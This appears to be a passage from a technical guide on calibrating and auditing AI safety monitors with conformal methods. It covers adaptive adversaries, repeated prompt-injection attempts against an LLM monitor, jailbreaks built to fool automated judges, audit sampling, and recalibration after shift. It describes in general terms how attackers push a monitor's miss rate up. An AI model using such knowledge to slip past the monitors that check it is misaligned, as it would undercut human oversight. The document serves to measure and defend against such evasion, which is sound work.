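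The new prompt must still be written without using those positives, and choosing among several new versions still requires a correction for multiple testing.

### Adversaries

Ordinary shift doesn't depend on the threshold, but an adversary sees what gets through and adjusts, so the new inputs depend on the threshold and therefore on the calibration data used to set it. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that weighting for covariate shift normally assumes no such dependence. Researchers have extended the weights to some cases where it exists, but to calculate them the user would have to know how the adversary responds.

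A bound on misses is more vulnerable to adversaries than a bound on false alarms. *ConformalGuard* notes that attackers who alter harmful emails can reduce the share that the detector catches but can't change the false-alarm rate, which depends only on legitimate emails. If a screener calibrates on positives, its bound applies to the texts that attackers control. Attackers who can submit reports of harmful messages may also be able to influence the calibration set.

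Ray proves a bound for an adversary that can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold. A single decision calibrated to α then has a miss rate of at most α + η, much like the bound for total variation distance. For an episode of H steps, calibrated so that the overall chance of a miss is at most α, the bound becomes α + Hη. A team can restore the original limit by calibrating each step to α/H − η, provided η is smaller than α/H. With ten steps and a 5% limit, η has to be below half a percentage point.

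The value of η is hard to determine. As Ray acknowledges, testing with known attacks gives only a lower bound on η, because a better attack might exist. The formula is therefore useful mainly for systems whose design limits what an adversary can change.

Jawad and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a monitor against attackers who can try again. They allowed up to 100 attempts at each attack in the BIPIA dataset and counted the attack as missed if the monitor let any attempt through. With the prompt that CRISP had certified at a 10% target, the miss rate stayed at or below 7% through all 100 attempts. With two prompts from ordinary optimisers, the miss rates were 33% and 37% on the first attempt, and both reached 80%, one after 40 attempts and the other after 100.

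CRISP's result is better than its certificate could guarantee. The prompt missed 2% of attacks on a single attempt. If every attempt had independently had that chance of getting through, 87% of attacks would have succeeded within 100 tries. The attempts were evidently far from independent, so a monitor that detected an attack usually detected its variants too. The prompt also often flagged harmless texts, and this strictness probably made it harder to get past.

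The certificate doesn't cover this test because it is limited to one attempt per attack, and Jawad and colleagues state that it doesn't extend to adaptive adversaries. A team could include repeated attempts in the calibration by treating each attacker's whole series of attempts as one example and counting it as a miss if any attempt gets through. The bound would then apply to attackers who persist in the same way and for as long as those in the calibration set, but not to attackers who find a new approach.

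## Checking and updating the bound during use

A safety monitor's threshold can stop meeting its target without anyone noticing, because people usually review only what the monitor flags. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 messages a day, 200 of them harmful. If it misses 2% of the harmful messages, reviewers see 196 of them. If a shift raises the miss rate to 16%, reviewers see 168. That drop is the only visible change, and it could equally mean that users sent fewer harmful messages. Complaints reveal some misses, but not a random sample of them.

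### Auditing exclusions at random

To measure the misses, the team has to label some of the messages that the monitor passed. A one-off sample is enough for a finished review, but a monitor needs an audit that keeps running:

1. Send each passed message to a reviewer with a known probability, say 10%, and record that probability.
2. Count each harmful message found this way as ten, because the audit skips nine out of ten. Harmful messages that the monitor flagged count once, since reviewers see all of them.
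3. Update a bound on the miss rate after every label.

After ten days at a miss rate of 2%, reviewers will have seen about 1,960 flagged harmful messages and the audit will have found about four more. Those four represent an estimated 40 missed messages, so the estimated miss rate is 40 / (1,960 + 40) = 2%.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) uses the same weighting for audits of service quality. It warns that ordinary confidence intervals generally fail when the team chooses samples adaptively or uses the results to decide when to stop.

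*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* avoids this with the betting method described earlier. Here the gambler starts with 1 unit and tests the claim that the monitor misses at least 5% of harmful messages. With a 10% audit and one reasonable choice of stake, each flagged harmful message raises the gambler's wealth by 0.26%, each miss that the audit finds halves it, and harmless messages don't change it.

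At a miss rate of exactly 5%, these gains and losses cancel on average. Suppose the stake is one unit each time. Out of 1,000 harmful messages, the monitor flags 950, for a total gain of 950 × 0.26% ≈ 2.5 units, and the audit finds five of the 50 misses, for a total loss of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 units. At this miss rate, the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can check it as often as it likes and stop when it reaches 20.

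| Misses found by the audit | Flagged harmful messages needed to rule out a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,140 |
| 1 | 1,404 |
| 2 | 1,668 |
| 5 | 2,459 |

If a monitor really misses 2%, the audit would typically need to run for about 13 days and find five misses. If the monitor passes about 7,840 messages a day, the audit requires 784 labels a day, or about 10,000 in total. At one minute per message, labeling would take roughly 165 hours.

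Auditing 20% of passed messages instead of 10% would take half as long and need about the same total number of labels. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) similarly gives guarantees for auditing changes to language model products that hold at any audit rate above zero, so a higher rate mainly shortens the audit.

Labelling the most suspicious messages more often also helps. Suppose the fifth of passed messages with the highest scores contains 80% of the misses. Auditing that fifth at 25% and the rest at 6.25% takes the same number of labels as auditing everything at 10%, but reduces the variance of the estimated number of misses by 40%. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* proves that, under a fixed labelling budget, the best probability of labelling a text is roughly proportional to how uncertain its loss is. In its tests on simulated data and images, such policies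 got closer to the best threshold than random labelling with the same number of labels.

#### Detecting a rise in the miss rate

The guarantee assumes that all messages come from one distribution. If the monitor works well for months and then deteriorates, the evidence from those months doesn't bound its current miss rate.

A second gambler can test the opposite claim, that the miss rate is still at most 5%. Each miss found by the audit now doubles the wealth, and each flagged harmful message lowers it by 0.53%. After months of good performance this gambler would have almost nothing left, so the team starts a new one every day. It splits the initial unit of wealth among them, giving 1/(k(k + 1)) to the gambler who starts on day k, so the first gets 1/2 and the second 1/6. These shares add up to 1, so if the alarm goes off when the combined wealth reaches 20, the chance of *ever* raising a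 false alarm is still at most 5%.

If the miss rate jumps to 16% on day 100, the alarm goes off after about nine days with a 10% audit and about five with a 20% audit. A rise to 8% would take about three months to detect with the 10% audit and these stakes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* uses a similar mixture of bets to decide when to reverse a product change. In its simulation, 2.5% of runs raised a false alarm, within the 5% allowed, although its guarantee relies on treating some estimated quantities as known.

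### Adaptive conformal inference

Another approach is to adjust the threshold after each result instead of testing whether it still works. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target α with a working target αₜ. Applied to a screener, the working target sets the threshold through the basic rule, and after each positive it changes to

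αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the screener excluded the positive and 0 if it kept it. The step size γ controls how fast the threshold adapts. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, each positive kept raises the working target by 0.025 percentage points, and each miss lowers it by 0.475 points. One miss therefore cancels 19 positives kept.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If the working target falls below 0, the screener keeps everything and can't miss, so the target rises again. If it goes above 1, the screener excludes everything and the target falls. The target therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which is possible only if misses and positives kept nearly balance over time. After T positives, the share missed differs from α by at most

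(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With the values above and a starting target of 5%, the bound is 191/T. It is 19 percentage points after 1,000 positives and one point after 19,100.

This guarantee covers the long-run average miss rate, but it doesn't limit the miss rate over any particular stretch, let alone the chance of missing an individual text. Suppose the screener keeps 950 positives in a row because they are all easy, which raises the working target from 5% to 28.75%. The next 50 positives are a new kind of attack, and the screener misses all of them. Its average miss rate over the 1,000 positives is still exactly 5%.

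A larger step size shortens such stretches but makes the threshold less stable. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict how much share prices would vary, with a target error rate of 10%. On the four stocks they show in detail, the adaptive method's error rate over any two-year window varied around 10% about as much as it would by chance alone, while the error rate with a fixed target strayed far from 10%. They chose those four from 12 because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

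Their paper also has a bound for shorter periods, but it requires strong assumptions, including a known amount of shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says none of these assumptions can reasonably be expected to hold in practice. It drops them and bounds how far the working target is from the ideal one over a period, if the error rate changes smoothly with the target.

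#### Adapting with spot checks

Adaptive conformal inference requires data on missed positives. If a team updates the target using only the positives that reviewers see, errₜ is always 0 and the working target only rises. With the values above, it reaches 100% after 3,800 kept positives, and the screener then excludes nearly everything.

In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) add random spot checks to find positives that the monitor misses. People review everything the monitor flags and a random fraction q of the rest. With q = 10%, a 5% target and a step size η of 0.01, each flagged positive raises the score threshold by 0.0005. Each miss found by a spot check lowers the threshold by 0.085, 170 times as much, because it also stands for misses that the spot checks didn't find.

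The share of positives escaping review, calculated as a ratio of expected numbers, provably differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/q) / n, where n is the expected number of positives. Here the bound is 110/n, so guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point takes 11,000 expected positives, or 55 days at 200 a day. The proof allows the stream to change in any way, even in response to the audits, but assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. The bound is weaker if audit results arrive in large batches.

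Gibbs and colleagues tested three versions of the method on two sets of model replies to harmful requests. GPT-5.4 judged each reply eight times, and the share of "safe" votes served as the confidence score. On SORRY-Bench, with 7,040 replies, all three versions came close to their targets. On StrongREJECT, which includes jailbreaks designed to fool automated judges, two of the three let slightly too many unsafe replies through. StrongREJECT has only 1,361 replies, about 286 of them unsafe, and a guarantee of this kind is loose with so few.

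Harmful messages usually make up a much smaller share of real traffic than the 21 to 30% in these tests, so the method would need far more messages to get as many positives. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits misses as a share of all decisions, but a monitor that passes everything can meet that limit when harmful messages are rare enough.

### Kotte's transfer tests

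In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and tested them on a very different one. Thresholds for finding names were calibrated on news articles and tested on social media posts or Wikipedia, and thresholds for answering questions were calibrated on trivia and tested on Google searches. The goal was an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given.

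| Method | Transfers that broke the target |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14 of 16 |
| Adaptive threshold, each of seven step sizes | 14 of 16 |
| Monitor that sees the correct answer to every case | 0 of 16 |

The last method, the full-feedback monitor, succeeded by deferring almost every case. It keeps an anytime-valid bound for each possible threshold and lets the model answer only at a threshold whose bound meets the target. The models got 40 to 84% of the new cases wrong, so the abstention floor was at least a third of them. The monitor did let models answer on easier streams, where one model answered 65% of the data-extraction cases at a 10% target and made no errors.

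The adaptive results are weak evidence against adaptive conformal inference, because the update seems to have the wrong sign. In the paper's version, an error lowers the confidence that the model needs to answer, so the model answers more often after a mistake. Gibbs and Candès's rule does the opposite. The results fit this reading, since at a step size of 0.01, half of the runs deferred at most 10% of cases even though 43 to 73% of the answers given were wrong.

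Even with the sign corrected, Kotte's rule might miss the target because it tracks errors as a share of *all* cases, including those the model doesn't answer. If the rule held that share at 10% while the model answered 20% of cases, half of the answers would be wrong.

#### The obstruction result

Kotte also proves that some guarantees are impossible when the system learns the outcome only of the answers it gives. Suppose a method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the error rate among its answers never exceeds the target. An adversary can make the first answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%, so the method can meet this guarantee against every adversary only if it almost never answers.

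The proof that the adaptive method fails doesn't depend on missing feedback, although Kotte concludes that missing feedback causes the failure. The adversary could just as easily make the first answer wrong for a system that had seen the outcome of every earlier case. The full-feedback monitor avoids this problem only because its theorem bounds average expected risk, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the errors observed so far.

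The systems in Kotte's result get feedback on the answers they give, which is where their errors do harm. A screener lacks this advantage because it gets feedback on the texts it keeps, while the harm comes from the positives it excludes. Labelling every excluded text would provide full feedback but defeat the purpose of screening. Random audits are a compromise that gives every excluded text some chance of being labelled.

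### Learning only from queries

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026) studies a system that either returns a list of possible labels for an input or requests the true label, but not both, so it never learns whether its own decisions were right. This resembles a monitor that either handles a message itself or sends it to a person.

Their method, OCPQ, chooses among a fixed set of M thresholds:

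1. With a small probability, ask for the true label. Work out how every threshold would have done on that input, and weight the result by the inverse of that probability.
2. Otherwise, pick a threshold at random, favouring those with the best estimated record, and return the resulting list.

A threshold earns a reward only when its list contains the true label, and shorter lists tend to earn more. The user sets a parameter β, the minimum reward for a list that contains the true label. For a stream of T inputs and a query probability of T^(−1/3), the expected share of inputs with a correct list is at least

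β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3).

Queries count as failures in this share. An adversary can make the stream as difficult as they like but has to fix it in advance, so they can't react to the system's decisions the way real attackers often do.

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts that are either safe or belong to one of 13 risk categories. Some prompts are ordinary ("vanilla"), and others are adversarial, meaning they disguise their intent. They trained a small classifier on vanilla prompts only. Its accuracy was 79% on vanilla test prompts and 59% on adversarial ones. They then ran OCPQ ten times on each of two streams, one of 8,584 vanilla prompts and one of 6,404 adversarial prompts, and queried about 5% of the labels.

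The share of correct lists stayed above the bound on both streams, but the adversarial prompts required longer lists. The table gives results on the adversarial stream with β = 0.75.

| Thresholds | Guaranteed share of correct lists | Observed share | Average labels per list, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 77.6% | 5.75 |
| 64 | 48% | 72.1% | 2.99 |

The guarantee is far below the observed results because the streams are short. With six thresholds, the bound gets within five percentage points of β after about 400,000 inputs and within one point after about 50 million. For comparison, the researchers ran adaptive conformal inference with the true label of every prompt. It gave shorter lists with the same share correct, but the researchers call the difference surprisingly small given how many more labels it used.

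These results don't give a miss rate for harmful prompts. A list counts as correct if it contains the right one of 14 labels, and the average includes safe prompts, so good results on safe prompts could obscure failures on harmful ones. Each stream contained only vanilla or only adversarial prompts, in random order, so the experiment didn't test a shift partway through. Skalse and colleagues did test such a shift on images, switching from clean to corrupted ones a third of the way through, and OCPQ recovered quickly.

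### When to recalibrate

Some changes call for recalibration before the screener processes another text, including a new model version, prompt or sampling setting, or a new definition of a positive. Others show up only during use:

- The audit alarm goes off.
- An audit or a complaint reveals a kind of positive that the calibration set lacks.
- The share of texts excluded, or the distribution of scores, changes sharply. This needs no labels, but it can have a harmless cause, such as a change in the negatives.

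A team should also recalibrate on a schedule, because an audit can take months to detect a small rise in the miss rate.

After an alarm, the team can lower the threshold or return to an earlier version of the screener while it collects new calibration positives. It shouldn't calibrate on all the positives that reviewers see, because nearly all of them were flagged, and flagged positives tend to be easy. With a 10% audit, it can combine all the positives the audit finds with a random 10% of the flagged ones, so that every positive has the same chance of selection. If there are 200 positives a day, this yields about 20, so in about three days, with no extra labelling, the team would have the 59 it needs for a high-probability guarantee at 5%.

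Frequent recalibration creates another multiple-testing problem. If a team recalibrates every month with δ = 5% and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 thresholds exceeds its target false-exclusion rate can be as high as 46%. Using δ/12 each time keeps that chance at or below 5%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) aims for a guarantee that covers every threshold in an unlimited sequence at once, as the calibration set grows.
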